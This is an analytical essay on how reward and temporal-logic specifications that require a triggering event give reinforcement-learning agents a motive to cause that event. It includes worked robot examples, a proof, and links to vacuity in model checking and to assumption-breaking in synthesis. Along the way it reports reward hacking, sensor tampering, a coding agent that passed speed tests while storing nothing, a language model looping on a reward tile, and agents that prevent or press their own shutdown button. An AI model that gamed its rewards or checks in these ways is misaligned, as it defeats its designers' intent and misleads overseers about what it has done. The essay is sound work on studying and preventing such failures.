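# When requiring a triggering event rewards an agent for causing it

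## What is a trigger, and is it a fault when none occurs?

Many of the instructions people give to machines are conditional. A cleaning robot has to mop up a spill if there is one, a server has to answer a request if one arrives, and a boiler's controller has to open a valve if the pressure climbs too high. The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply, and the response is what the machine must then do. Such an instruction doesn't specify whether the trigger should occur in the first place. This is harmless when the machine cannot influence the trigger, but machines that act on their surroundings often can. If a designer rewards the response, such a machine may earn more reward by causing the trigger.

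The usual illustration is a fictional office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) of how machine-learning systems cause accidents. They warn that if the robot earns reward for cleaning messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". They class this as reward hacking, their term for a solution that meets the objective as the designer wrote it but defeats what the designer wanted.

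The worry is at least two decades older. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider a vacuum-cleaning agent whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they predict that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition, the agent instead repeatedly dumps the dirt it has collected back onto the floor and cleans it up again.

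The textbook's remedy is to reward a clean floor, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. An agent that dumps dirt then earns fewer points for as long as the dirt lies there, and removing it only restores the agent's earlier scoring rate. The general advice is to measure what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. This is good advice, but the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of a bag of dirt, as noted in the 1995 footnote. The advice also works better for floors than for some other duties. A comparable measure for a help desk would award a point for every minute with no unanswered questions, so a help desk that nobody could find would get the maximum score because it would receive no questions.

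### The response requirement

Defining the duty exactly makes both failures easier to see. The setting is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a last step. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment moves, perhaps with some randomness, to a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and researchers usually compare policies by the expected sum of rewards over an episode.

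Designers who want to write rules about what happens during an episode attach labels to its states. A label is a named event that is either true or false at a given step: let p stand for "there is a fresh spill" and q for "the robot cleans the floor". Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a study of what it means for a trained agent to satisfy a specification, points out that these labels are the only channel through which a rule can refer to anything that happens in the environment. The rules themselves are formulas of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Two of the operators matter here. In an episode whose last step is H:

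- F q holds at step i if q is true at some step from i to H ("q happens, now or later").
- G q holds at step i if q is true at every step from i to H ("q holds from now on").

The response requirement combines them as G(p → F q), which means that at every step, if the trigger occurs, the response occurs at that step or a later one. Cleaning before a spill does not count for that spill, but a single cleaning can satisfy the requirement for two earlier spills. The robot must clean by the end of the episode, so a spill at the last step breaks the rule unless the robot cleans in that same step.

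Three short episodes show how the rule classifies behavior and what happens when the designer adds F p, which requires that a trigger occur at some time.

| Episode | Events, step by step | G(p → F q) | F p | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | none, none, none, none | holds | fails | fails |
| Answered | none, p, none, q | holds | holds | holds |
| Ignored | none, p, none, none | fails | holds | fails |

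The quiet episode satisfies the response requirement G(p → F q) because "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a prohibition, ¬F(p ∧ G ¬q), which means that the trigger p never occurs without the response q occurring then or later. An episode with no trigger cannot violate this prohibition. Satisfying a requirement only because the trigger is absent is called vacuous satisfaction.

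The obvious repair is to add F p, the simplest example of a non-vacuity requirement. The two formulas together hold only if there is at least one spill and the robot cleans up every spill. A day without spills now fails, as the designer intended. Under the response requirement alone, such a day was as good as one with a spill and a prompt cleaning, but now it is as bad as a day when the robot leaves coffee on the carpet.

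Bacchiani evaluates formulas by a method called progression, which tracks at each step what the rest of the episode must still satisfy. Under the response requirement alone, a robot has no unmet requirement until there is a spill, and it meets the new requirement by cleaning. With F p added, the robot starts the morning with an unmet requirement, and cleaning can't help until something spills. Suppose the designer gives a reward at the end of each episode that satisfies the formula, which is a common way of turning a specification into a training signal. If nothing has spilled by late afternoon, the robot can earn that reward only if there is a spill, and it may be able to cause one by knocking over a nearby cup.

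Trigger manufacture means causing the trigger in order to get credit for the response, while trigger avoidance means preventing the trigger so that no response is required. The response requirement allows avoidance. F p rules avoidance out but can reward manufacture. Whether the agent benefits from pushing the cup depends on the size of the reward, the penalties and the chance that someone else spills first, so we need values for these to settle the question.

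### Where the worry about vacuity comes from

Engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction in hardware before anyone trained agents on temporal formulas. They used model checking, in which a program determines whether a temporal property is true of a model of a circuit or protocol and produces a counterexample if it is not. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard example: the property that an acknowledgment follows every request is true of any system that never receives a request. The model checker reports success, and the engineer may conclude that the acknowledgment logic works even though no run ever used it. Beatty and Bryant had described the problem in 1994, calling it "antecedent failure".

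Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously, a figure that is often cited. As Gurfinkel and Chechik quote it, the figure refers to the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, so it describes early drafts at one company and doesn't estimate how many specifications stay vacuous after engineers have worked on them. Beer and colleagues added that vacuous passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment, which seems too strong as a general rule. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to other studies, the people doing the verification do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

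Beer and colleagues also supplied a test. Part of a formula is irrelevant in a given system if one can replace it with any other formula without changing the verdict. Where the part appears only once, it is enough to try whichever constant, "true" or "false", makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. For the response requirement, this means replacing F q with "false", which turns G(p → F q) into G ¬p, "the trigger never occurs". If the system also satisfies G ¬p, the response was irrelevant to its satisfying the original requirement.

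Bacchiani applies the same substitution to learned policies, using FrozenLake, a small grid world often used as a benchmark. The agent must reach a goal square and avoid holes. A further clause, G(act → F reset), requires it to visit a square labeled "reset" at some point after visiting one labeled "act". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One passes through "act" and later "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification with certainty and earn the same reward, so a standard evaluation cannot distinguish them. If "reset" is replaced with something impossible, the route that avoids "act" still satisfies the specification, but the route through "act" fails.

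That does not count against the detour. Nothing in the example suggests that anyone needs the agent to visit "act", and Bacchiani declines to rank the outcomes of the audit from good to bad. The example does show that the environment did not force the clause to be idle, since an equally successful route exercises it.

In Gurfinkel and Chechik's circuit example, the environment controls the requests, so their absence suggests something odd in the model of the environment. A trained agent may control the requests itself. If answering a request takes effort and an episode without requests earns just as much reward, training favors a policy that prevents them. Repairs also have different effects in the two settings. After a vacuity warning, an engineer rechecks the specification and the circuit stays the same, whereas adding a term to the reward changes what the agent learns to do.

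### Which absences are faults

Before adding F p, a designer needs to know whether the absence of the trigger is a problem. That depends partly on whether the trigger is harmful, neutral or wanted. A spill is a harmful trigger. The response exists only to limit the damage, and ideally it is never needed. A request is typically a neutral trigger. Someone who installs a help desk wants good answers to the questions that arrive but isn't trying to get more of them. An inspection is a wanted trigger because it finds defects that would otherwise stay hidden, and the building's owner would be worse off without it.

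F p expresses a real goal only when the trigger is wanted. If p is a spill, the formula requires damage, and if p is a request, it adds a preference that the designer never had. Whether a trigger is wanted depends on the circumstances as well as the kind of event. A spill is wanted when staff pour water on the floor of a test hall to see how the robot copes, but the same puddle in a corridor would be a nuisance.

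We also need to know why the trigger did not occur. It may have been chance, and nothing the agent did made the difference. The agent may have prevented the trigger in a way its designer would welcome, or it may have evaded the duty. The office robot can illustrate each case.

| Trigger | Absent by chance | Absent through legitimate prevention | Absent through evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a spill | Nobody drops anything | The robot moves a cup away from the edge of a desk | The robot blocks the kitchen door so that nobody can carry coffee |
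| Neutral: a request | Nobody asks for anything | The robot empties the bins before anyone has to ask | The robot hides when people come near |
| Wanted: an inspection | The inspector is ill | The robot reports a burst pipe and the manager postpones the visit | The robot locks the inspector out |

The robot is at fault only when it evades the inspection. The owner loses something whenever an inspection is missed, but if the inspector is ill, the sensible response is to reschedule, and changing the robot's reward would not have helped. The example of the hiding robot comes from Amodei and colleagues, who imagine it staying out of sight so that people cannot tell it about new kinds of mess.

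Telling prevention from evasion takes judgment. It helps to check whether the need behind the trigger has gone away. An agent that empties the bins early removes the reason for asking, while one that hides to avoid the request leaves the bins full. This check is not sufficient, though. Blocking the kitchen door prevents coffee spills and the need to clean them, but it is a bad way to keep a carpet dry because people in the office want their coffee. The underlying difficulty, which Amodei and colleagues describe when they discuss side effects, is that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats all the others as unimportant.

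A formula built only from p and q cannot express this judgment. An episode without a spill has the same labels whether the robot moved the cup, blocked the door or did nothing relevant, so any such formula must treat all three cases alike. All three satisfy the response requirement and violate F p, including the one in which the robot did its owner a favor. Such a formula also cannot distinguish a colleague knocking over the cup from the robot doing so, since p is true in both cases. A designer could add labels that record who caused what, but that requires a way to establish causes, which is harder than detecting a spill.

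Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the general problem the requirement gap, the difference between what the people responsible want and what they have managed to write down. In one of their cases, a coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test, but its version stored nothing. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code could compute each one whenever a test read it. Nobody had written that a store must keep the values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues concede that few people would think to. "Do not knock over the coffee yourself" is the same kind of requirement. A formal proof would not reveal that such a requirement is missing, because it establishes only that the behavior meets the written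 requirements.

Philosophers make the same point about promises. A person who has made a promise has reason to keep it, but nobody has reason to make promises just to keep them. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, uses that parallel in a theory of well-being. He argues that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence, and so give us no reason to create happy people. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, rejects the theory but explains that a conditional reason of this kind is a reason to make a material implication true. The response requirement contains the same kind of implication. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is as good as having no desire at all, so nobody gains by creating a desire in order to satisfy it. A serious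 objection is that getting rid of a desire would then be as good as fulfilling it. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, imagines a prisoner who longs to be free and can either try a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that is certain to remove the longing forever. Fehige's view seems to recommend the pill, which Hemmerich finds absurd. Yet the rival views that Hemmerich examines, which treat each new satisfied desire as a gain, imply that an adult becomes better off by forming the desire to live past the age of five.

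The prisoner takes the pill to avoid the trigger, and the adult makes an easy wish to bring one about. A rule that assigns a single fixed value when the trigger is absent therefore seems bound to encourage one or the other in some cases. But avoidance is sometimes right. As Aaron's account of the implication shows, someone who knows she will break a promise can make "if I promise, I deliver" true only by not promising. The same holds for a robot with a broken mop. It cannot clean, so the response requirement reduces to G ¬p, and its owner would want it to stay away from the coffee cups.

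### Causing an event and misreporting one

So far the labels have been accurate, with p true exactly when there was a spill. Real systems depend on sensors and logs, and an agent can sometimes gain by making the record wrong. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for seeing no messes, which might disable its vision or cover the messes with material it cannot see through. They also describe an agent that plays a board game and might tamper with the sensor that counts the score, a form of wireheading. In each case the record no longer matches the world, because the mess remains but the robot sees none, or the score rises without any play to justify it.

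Trigger manufacture involves no such discrepancy. The coffee is on the floor, the camera records it correctly, and the robot does mop it up. It therefore needs a different remedy. A second camera, or a log that the robot cannot write to, makes false reports harder but does not stop the robot from causing real spills. Better sensing can even make manufacture a more reliable source of reward, since fewer of the robot's own spills will go uncredited. Manufacture can also do physical damage, since pushing over a cup may ruin the carpet, whereas reporting an imaginary spill earns the robot an undeserved reward but leaves the floor dry.

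The absence of a trigger can likewise be real or falsified. A robot that locks out the inspector has prevented the inspection, and an accurate log will show that none took place. Someone can discover the lockout only by asking why the inspection did not happen. If the inspector came and the robot deleted the entry, the log is false, and the inspector's own notes would be enough to expose it.

Some cases are easy to misclassify. Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach consumption ordinarily tracks the amount of cleaning done. Such a robot might pour bleach down the drain "to give the appearance of success". Although that sounds like a false report, the robot really has used the bleach and the meter reading is correct, so a more accurate meter would not solve the problem.

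## When does it pay an agent to cause the trigger?

Whether a cleaning robot gains by pushing over a cup depends on a few numbers. Suppose that each working day is one episode and has at most one spill. If the robot does nothing about the cups, somebody knocks one over with probability q = 0.2, or one day in five. (Inside a temporal formula, the letter q still stands for cleaning.) Each morning the robot chooses among three actions:

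- Guard: it moves the cups away from the edges of the desks, which costs g = 0.02 and rules out a spill that day.
- Leave: it ignores the cups, which costs nothing, and there is a spill with probability 0.2.
- Make: it pushes a cup over, which costs m = 0.05 and makes a spill certain.

If there is a spill, the robot can try once to clean it up, no matter who caused it. The attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.9. The designer deducts c = 0.1 from the robot's reward for trying, to discourage it from wasting time and battery power.

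Rule A turns the response requirement into a reward by giving the robot 1 at the end of the day unless a spill has gone uncleaned. Rule B adds F p, so it gives 1 only if there was a spill and the robot cleaned it up. Under either rule, a robot faced with a spill should clean it, since the attempt is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0. A day without a spill is worth 1 under Rule A and 0 under Rule B. Leaving the cups alone under Rule A earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 on average, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

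| Action | Chance of a spill | Expected reward, Rule A | Expected reward, Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Leave | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Make | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The robot does best to guard the cup under Rule A and to push it over under Rule B, where guarding is its worst option. Causing a spill earns 0.75 under both rules. Rule B's added demand makes causing the trigger better than avoiding it only because quiet days no longer earn a reward.

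### The value gap and its two thresholds

The comparison comes down to one quantity. Write V₁ for the robot's expected reward if there is a spill, after the cost of cleaning, and V₀ for its expected reward if there is none. Neither includes the cost of guarding or making. The value gap is Δ = V₁ − V₀. The three actions are then worth:

- Guard: V₀ − g
- Leave: V₀ + qΔ
- Make: V₀ + Δ − m

Making beats leaving when (1 − q)Δ > m, that is, when Δ > m/(1 − q). The factor is 1 − q because pushing the cup changes the outcome only on days when nobody would otherwise have spilled anything. Guarding beats leaving when −qΔ > g, that is, when Δ < −g/q. The factor here is q because guarding changes the outcome only on days when somebody would have spilled something.

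With the robot's numbers, the upper threshold is 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 and the lower one is −0.02/0.2 = −0.1. The robot leaves the spill to chance when Δ is between them. Rule A gives Δ = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is below the lower threshold, and Rule B gives Δ = 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which is nearly thirteen times the upper one. Under Rule B, the robot could still have an incentive to push the cup even if a designer got several of the costs badly wrong.

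Decision analysts use the same quantities to value influence over uncertain events. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) defines the "value of do" as the most that a decision maker should pay to fix an uncertain variable at its best value instead of leaving it alone. Under Rule B the best value is "spill", and fixing it is worth (1 − q)Δ = 0.64. Under Rule A the best value is "no spill", and fixing that is worth −qΔ = 0.04. The paper explains the related value of control by imagining a wizard who is paid to fix the variable. The robot can fix it without help, and under Rule B it gives up 0.05 to do so, which is less than the 0.64 it gains.

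Shachter and Heckerman also warn that an intervention often changes more than its target. The formulas above assume that a spill the robot makes is just like one somebody else makes. If pushing the cup also breaks it, and the designer's reward penalizes broken cups, the loss belongs in m and raises the threshold. The robot can also choose which spill to make, which it can't do with accidents. It might be certain to clean up a little water on the tiles beside the mop cupboard, and then making a spill earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85 instead of 0.75. An agent that causes its own triggers will therefore tend to cause ones that are easy to deal with.

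Research on whether AI systems would let people switch them off contains a very similar model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. Even an agent with a slight preference does not leave the matter to chance, because Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the outcome and not about which of the three actions it took. For the robot this would mean g = m = 0, and both thresholds would shrink to zero. Thorstad notes that some replies to Thornley reject the assumption. It is plainly false for a robot whose own effort reduces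 its payoff, though if the reduction is small, the robot leaves the trigger to chance only within a narrow band of preferences.

Thornley's model also covers cases where the agent can't fully control whether the cup spills. If guarding only lowers the chance of a spill to f and pushing only raises it to h, the thresholds become −g/(q − f) and m/(h − q). If a pushed cup often lands upright, so that h = 0.6, the upper threshold doubles to 0.125, though this would make no difference under Rule B.

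### How large a bonus can the designer add?

A more cautious designer might keep Rule A and add a bonus b whenever the robot cleans up a spill. A quiet day still earns 1, so the robot has something to lose by ending it. A spill is now worth 0.9(1 + b) − 0.1, which gives

Δ = −0.2 + 0.9b.

The value gap reaches the lower threshold at b ≈ 0.11 and the upper one at b ≈ 0.29. Below 0.11 the robot still guards the cups, between the two values it leaves them alone, and above 0.29 it pushes them over. So a bonus of less than a third of the main reward can produce manufacture. If the designer gives the bonus for any spill, cleaned or not, which adds F p as a separate term with weight b, then Δ = −0.2 + b and manufacture begins at a slightly smaller bonus, about 0.26.

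The middle range is appealing for a neutral trigger such as a request, where the designer wants the agent neither to prevent nor to provoke the event, but the range shifts when any other parameter changes. The value gap is Δ = s(1 + b) − c − 1, so it rises with the robot's success rate at cleaning, s. With a bonus of 0.2 and s = 0.9, the gap is −0.02 and the robot leaves the cups alone. If a better mop raises s to 1, the gap rises to 0.1, which is above the threshold. The robot's behavior switches at a success rate of about 0.97. A designer who tuned the bonus on an early version of the robot and then improved its cleaning would have created an incentive to cause the trigger without changing the reward.

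### Rare triggers

The upper threshold m/(1 − q) is lowest when q is close to zero. Spills then hardly ever happen by themselves, so pushing a cup almost always changes the outcome, and the robot would gain almost nothing by waiting for an accident. The next table varies q and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Chance of a spill by itself | Best action, Rule A | Leave, Rule B | Make, Rule B | Best action, Rule B |
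|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Leave | 0.008 | 0.75 | Make |
| 0.2 | Guard | 0.16 | 0.75 | Make |
| 0.5 | Guard | 0.40 | 0.75 | Make |
| 0.95 | Guard | 0.76 | 0.75 | Leave |

Under Rule B, the robot stops pushing cups only if accidents happen on more than about 94% of days. Under Rule A, guarding is worth the effort only if the chance of a spill exceeds 10%.

The first row deserves the most attention because a designer is most likely to choose F p there. When spills occur on one day in a hundred, a robot under Rule A does nothing to prevent or avoid them, but it still has few to clean. Testers who watch it for a month will probably never see it clean, and they may reasonably worry that the response requirement has not been tested. If they respond by paying only for days with a cleaned spill, they introduce that rule in the case where an honest robot would earn least and a dishonest one would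 gain most by causing spills.

A robot that can wait does a little better than the table suggests. It can wait until late afternoon and push a cup over only if nothing has spilled that day. With q = 0.2, this earns 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.76 under Rule B. By the end of the day no chance of an accident remains, so the threshold falls from 0.0625 to m, which is 0.05. The robot's log would show a spill every day, with a fifth of them accidental and the rest caused by the robot shortly before closing.

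### What the designer loses

The figures so far have been the robot's rewards. Suppose the designer values a day without a spill at 1, a day with a cleaned spill at 0.8, because the spill slightly damages the carpet, and a day with an uncleaned spill at 0. If we ignore the robot's effort, guarding is worth 1 to the designer, leaving is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.944, and making is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

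For this hazard, the remedy does more harm than the problem it fixes. Under Rule A, the robot can satisfy the requirement vacuously by guarding the cups, at no loss to the designer. Rule B prevents this, but the designer then loses 0.28 a day. Even a robot that ignored the cups would serve the office better than one rewarded for proving that it can clean.

That verdict depends on how the robot guards. Moving cups is harmless, but blocking the kitchen door is not, so the designer should value guarding less when it means blocking the door. If the blocked door does the office more than 0.056 of harm a day, the designer would rather the robot left things alone. The harm would have to exceed 0.28 a day before a daily spill was better than a blocked door, and a sensible designer would then forbid blocking the door.

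*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Rule B and the designer's preferences fit this definition, because Rule B exactly reverses the designer's ranking of all three actions. Rule A ranks them as the designer does.

The definition is very strict, though. If the robot may randomize, even Rule A fails it. Suppose a robot guards on nine days out of ten and makes a spill on the tenth. The designer prefers it to a robot that always leaves the cups alone, by 0.972 to 0.944, but Rule A gives the second robot the higher score, by 0.96 to 0.957. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, two reward functions avoid this kind of disagreement only if they rank every policy alike or if one of them is constant. Here the disagreement does little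 harm, since the best policy under Rule A is still the designer's favorite. The disagreement is much worse under Rule B, where the best policy is the one the designer likes least.

The same arithmetic can favor Rule B when the owner wants the trigger to occur. Suppose the trigger is an inspection that the robot can request. The owner values a day without an inspection at 0.3, a day with one that the robot handles properly at 1, and a day with one that it bungles at 0. Preventing the inspection is then worth 0.3 to the owner, leaving it to chance 0.42, and requesting it 0.9. Rule B ranks the actions in the same order. The owner also has a value gap, which is +0.6 for the inspection and −0.28 for the spill, and F p does damage when it gives the agent a gap of the opposite sign.

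### Payment for each mess

Rule B rewards one spill a day. Once the robot has made a spill and cleaned it, F p holds for the rest of the episode, and a second spill would only put the reward at risk. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that creates work for itself, but that robot has a different kind of reward, which it earns for every mess it cleans.

If the robot receives one point for each mess it cleans, pushing a cup and mopping up nets 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 points on average, and the robot can keep repeating the cycle. If a cycle takes half an hour, the robot can complete sixteen in an eight-hour day and earn 12 points, compared with 0.16 for a robot that waits for the usual accidents. Even a large cut in the payment can leave the loop profitable. When an accident is unlikely in the time that a cycle takes, any payment above (m + c)/s, or about 0.17 of a point for each mess, is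 enough. This threshold is well below the 0.29 at which a bonus on top of Rule A becomes dangerous, because a robot paid only for each mess has no quiet-day reward to lose.

Amodei and colleagues consider capping the total reward, among other remedies. A cap of one point a day would end the loop after a cycle or two. The robot would still push over the first cup, so the designer would be back in roughly the same position as under Rule B.

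Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed a loop like this when they gave language models text versions of small grid worlds. In one, Boat Race, the agent collects reward by entering tiles marked with arrows, and the designer wants it to go round the course. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly stepped onto a single arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped back. In the episode they illustrate, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, then continued doing so. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

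This is good evidence that a capable model can settle into such a loop, but poor evidence that it did so because the loop earned the most reward. GPT-5-mini collected an average reward of 9.43, whereas the model that completed laps collected 24.07. The prompts did not explain what earned reward, so each model had to work that out from what happened, seeing only the last four steps of history. The calculation for the cleaning robot applies to an agent that has found its best policy, but GPT-5-mini stopped looking once it had found one that worked.

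### The result without the numbers

The link between F p and manufacture does not depend on the particular costs. Suppose the designer pays a fixed reward for each episode that satisfies both F p and the response requirement, pays nothing for any other episode and charges nothing for actions. If at least one policy satisfies both formulas with certainty, then under every optimal policy the trigger occurs with certainty. The proof takes three steps:

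1. The expected reward of a policy is the fixed reward times the probability that an episode satisfies both formulas. An optimal policy therefore maximizes that probability, as Bacchiani observes for rewards of this kind.
2. Some policy achieves a probability of 1, so every optimal policy must achieve it too.
3. An episode that satisfies both formulas satisfies F p, so it contains the trigger. The trigger therefore has probability 1 under every optimal policy.

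The argument holds however often the trigger would occur by itself. If spills happen by accident on 1% of days, an optimal policy has to cause one on the other 99%. The argument does assume that F p requires p to occur during the episode, and it would fail if the requirement were only that a spill remain possible.

A theorem of Bacchiani's explains where the policy of manufacturing the trigger comes from. If one formula implies another, a policy that satisfies the stronger one with certainty is optimal for both. The response requirement combined with F p, which requires the trigger to occur eventually, implies the response requirement alone. So a robot that pushes over a cup each morning and has a perfect mop was already optimal under the response requirement alone, tied with robots that guard against spills and robots that do nothing. Adding F p breaks the tie by ruling out the other robots.

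The robot in the example has an imperfect mop and its actions reduce its reward, so only a weaker version of the theorem applies to it. Under Rule B, the robot earns at most 0 on a day without a spill and at most 1 on a day with one. Any policy with an expected reward of v must therefore have a spill on at least a fraction v of days. The robot can earn an expected 0.75 by pushing a cup every morning, so its best policy has spills on at least 75% of days, compared with 20% in an undisturbed office. The bound also holds for policies far more elaborate than the three actions in the table.

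Bacchiani also tested a case where the agent fully controls the trigger. In the FrozenLake grid world, one group of agents trained on an objective that required a visit to the square labeled "act", and another trained on an objective that forbade it. Both objectives were fully achievable, and the ordinary task reward was the same. In all 50 runs of each group, the agent learned to visit or avoid the square as its objective required. The setting is tiny and the visit did no harm, but the result confirms that a learner will cause an event that its reward requires.

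The first step of the proof needs more care when a task never ends. Designers then usually convert a formula into a stream of rewards, and either discount later rewards or take a long-run average. The certainty result carries over only if the conversion is "optimality-preserving", which *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) defines to mean that any policy maximizing the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had left open whether a conversion that works step by step could have this property without knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. For discounted rewards, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption common in this literature, that there is a bound on the rewards and a discount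 factor for which the conversion is optimality-preserving. With a badly chosen discount factor, a policy that maximizes the reward may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

An agent may also fail to learn an optimal policy. One of Bacchiani's harder grid worlds required the agent to visit colored squares in a set order. Agents rewarded only at the end of a successful episode never learned to satisfy the specification in 28 runs, some of which lasted up to two million episodes. With extra rewards for progress toward satisfying the specification, all 28 runs succeeded. Bacchiani proves that these extra rewards don't change which policies are optimal. Adding them to Rule B to speed up learning would presumably also help the robot discover the cup.

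### What has to be true for manufacture to pay

The agent must first be able to influence the trigger, and the trigger must influence the reward. Causal influence diagrams make this easy to check because they draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave an early criterion that, in essence, flagged any variable with a path of arrows to the reward. It would flag a leaking roof that also wets the carpet, even though the robot cannot reach the roof. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, and proves that a diagram allows one only if a path leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward.

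The test is useful for ruling incentives out, but it cannot distinguish Rule A from Rule B because they have the same diagram, in which the robot's choice affects the spill and the spill affects the reward. The diagram shows that the robot may have a reason to interfere with spills, but not whether it will prevent or cause them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not measure the relative strength of incentives. The incentive's direction and strength depend on Δ and the two thresholds.

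The agent must also be able to respond to the trigger, but it need not do so well. Under Rule B the value gap is s − c, so making a spill beats leaving things alone whenever the success rate s exceeds 0.1625. A robot whose mop works one time in five would still push the cup, earning 0.05 instead of 0.02, and four out of five of the spills it made would stay on the carpet. The designer's value for a day when this robot makes a spill is only 0.16. The incentive disappears only when the robot cleans so badly that an attempt is barely worth making.

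Finally, any penalty in the reward for causing the trigger must be too small to deter the agent. A penalty for pushing a cup adds to m. Under Rule B, it would have to exceed 0.59 to deter a robot that must decide in the morning, and 0.75 to deter one that can wait to see whether the day stays quiet.

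## Is it safer to require that a trigger can occur than that it does?

F p causes trouble because it requires a spill on every successful day. A designer who only wants to stop the robot from blocking the kitchen door could instead require that a spill remain possible. The proof that every optimal policy causes the trigger does not apply to this weaker requirement. The idea comes from reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller from a temporal-logic specification. Researchers in that field needed it because their tools kept producing controllers that avoided having to perform the required tasks.

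### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A synthesis tool treats the specification as a game between two players who take turns forever. The environment chooses the inputs, such as whether a request arrives, and the system chooses the outputs, such as whether to grant it. A specification is realizable if some rule for choosing outputs satisfies it whatever the inputs are. The tool either finds such a rule or reports that none exists. Few useful guarantees can be met for every input, so engineers usually add assumptions about the environment and ask for a system that satisfies "assumptions imply guarantees".

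Like the response requirement, this implication holds whenever its first half is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares it to a coach's promise to the team's owners that the team will win if no player gets injured. The coach can work hard to win, or can satisfy the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their formal example is a system that grants requests:

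(GF request ∧ G(request → X(¬request W grant))) → G(request → X grant)

Here X means "at the next step", GF means "again and again, forever", and "a W b" means that a holds until b occurs, or forever if b never does. The environment is supposed to keep sending requests, but not to repeat a request before it has received a grant. In return, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification:

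1. If no request ever arrives, the first assumption is false.
2. If a request arrives, no grant follows, so the second assumption forbids all further requests.
3. If the environment obeys, it sends only one request, and the first assumption is false. If it sends another, the second assumption is false.

The system therefore wins without serving anybody.

Many tools rule out this trick. They use GR(1), a restricted class of formulas for which synthesis is much faster, and require the system to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. A system that withholds the first grant then loses, because it breaks its guarantee before the environment has broken anything. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick works again if the grant is due "eventually" rather than "at the next step". The guarantee is then the response requirement, G(request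 → F grant). The system can withhold the grant without ever definitely failing, because it could still grant the request later.

Existing tools do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a six-cell maze that must keep visiting two opposite corners, which it can reach only through a middle passage. A second robot shares the maze. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, so it cannot block the passage forever. The first robot could wait for the second to pass, but the synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. The first robot waits until the second has left its starting corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit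 its own.

In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) call specifications that allow this "non-well-separated" and study how to detect them. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) run such a check in software that builds controllers for robots, including a quadcopter. The check replaces the system's guarantees with one it cannot meet, a substitution that resembles the one in the vacuity test. If the system can still win, it must be doing so by making the assumptions false. In this software, the check only produces a warning, but a separate audit of the finished strategy stops the software from building a controller if the robot could get stuck where it cannot reach its goal. Some strategies that satisfied their specifications failed that audit.

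### Keeping the environment's options open

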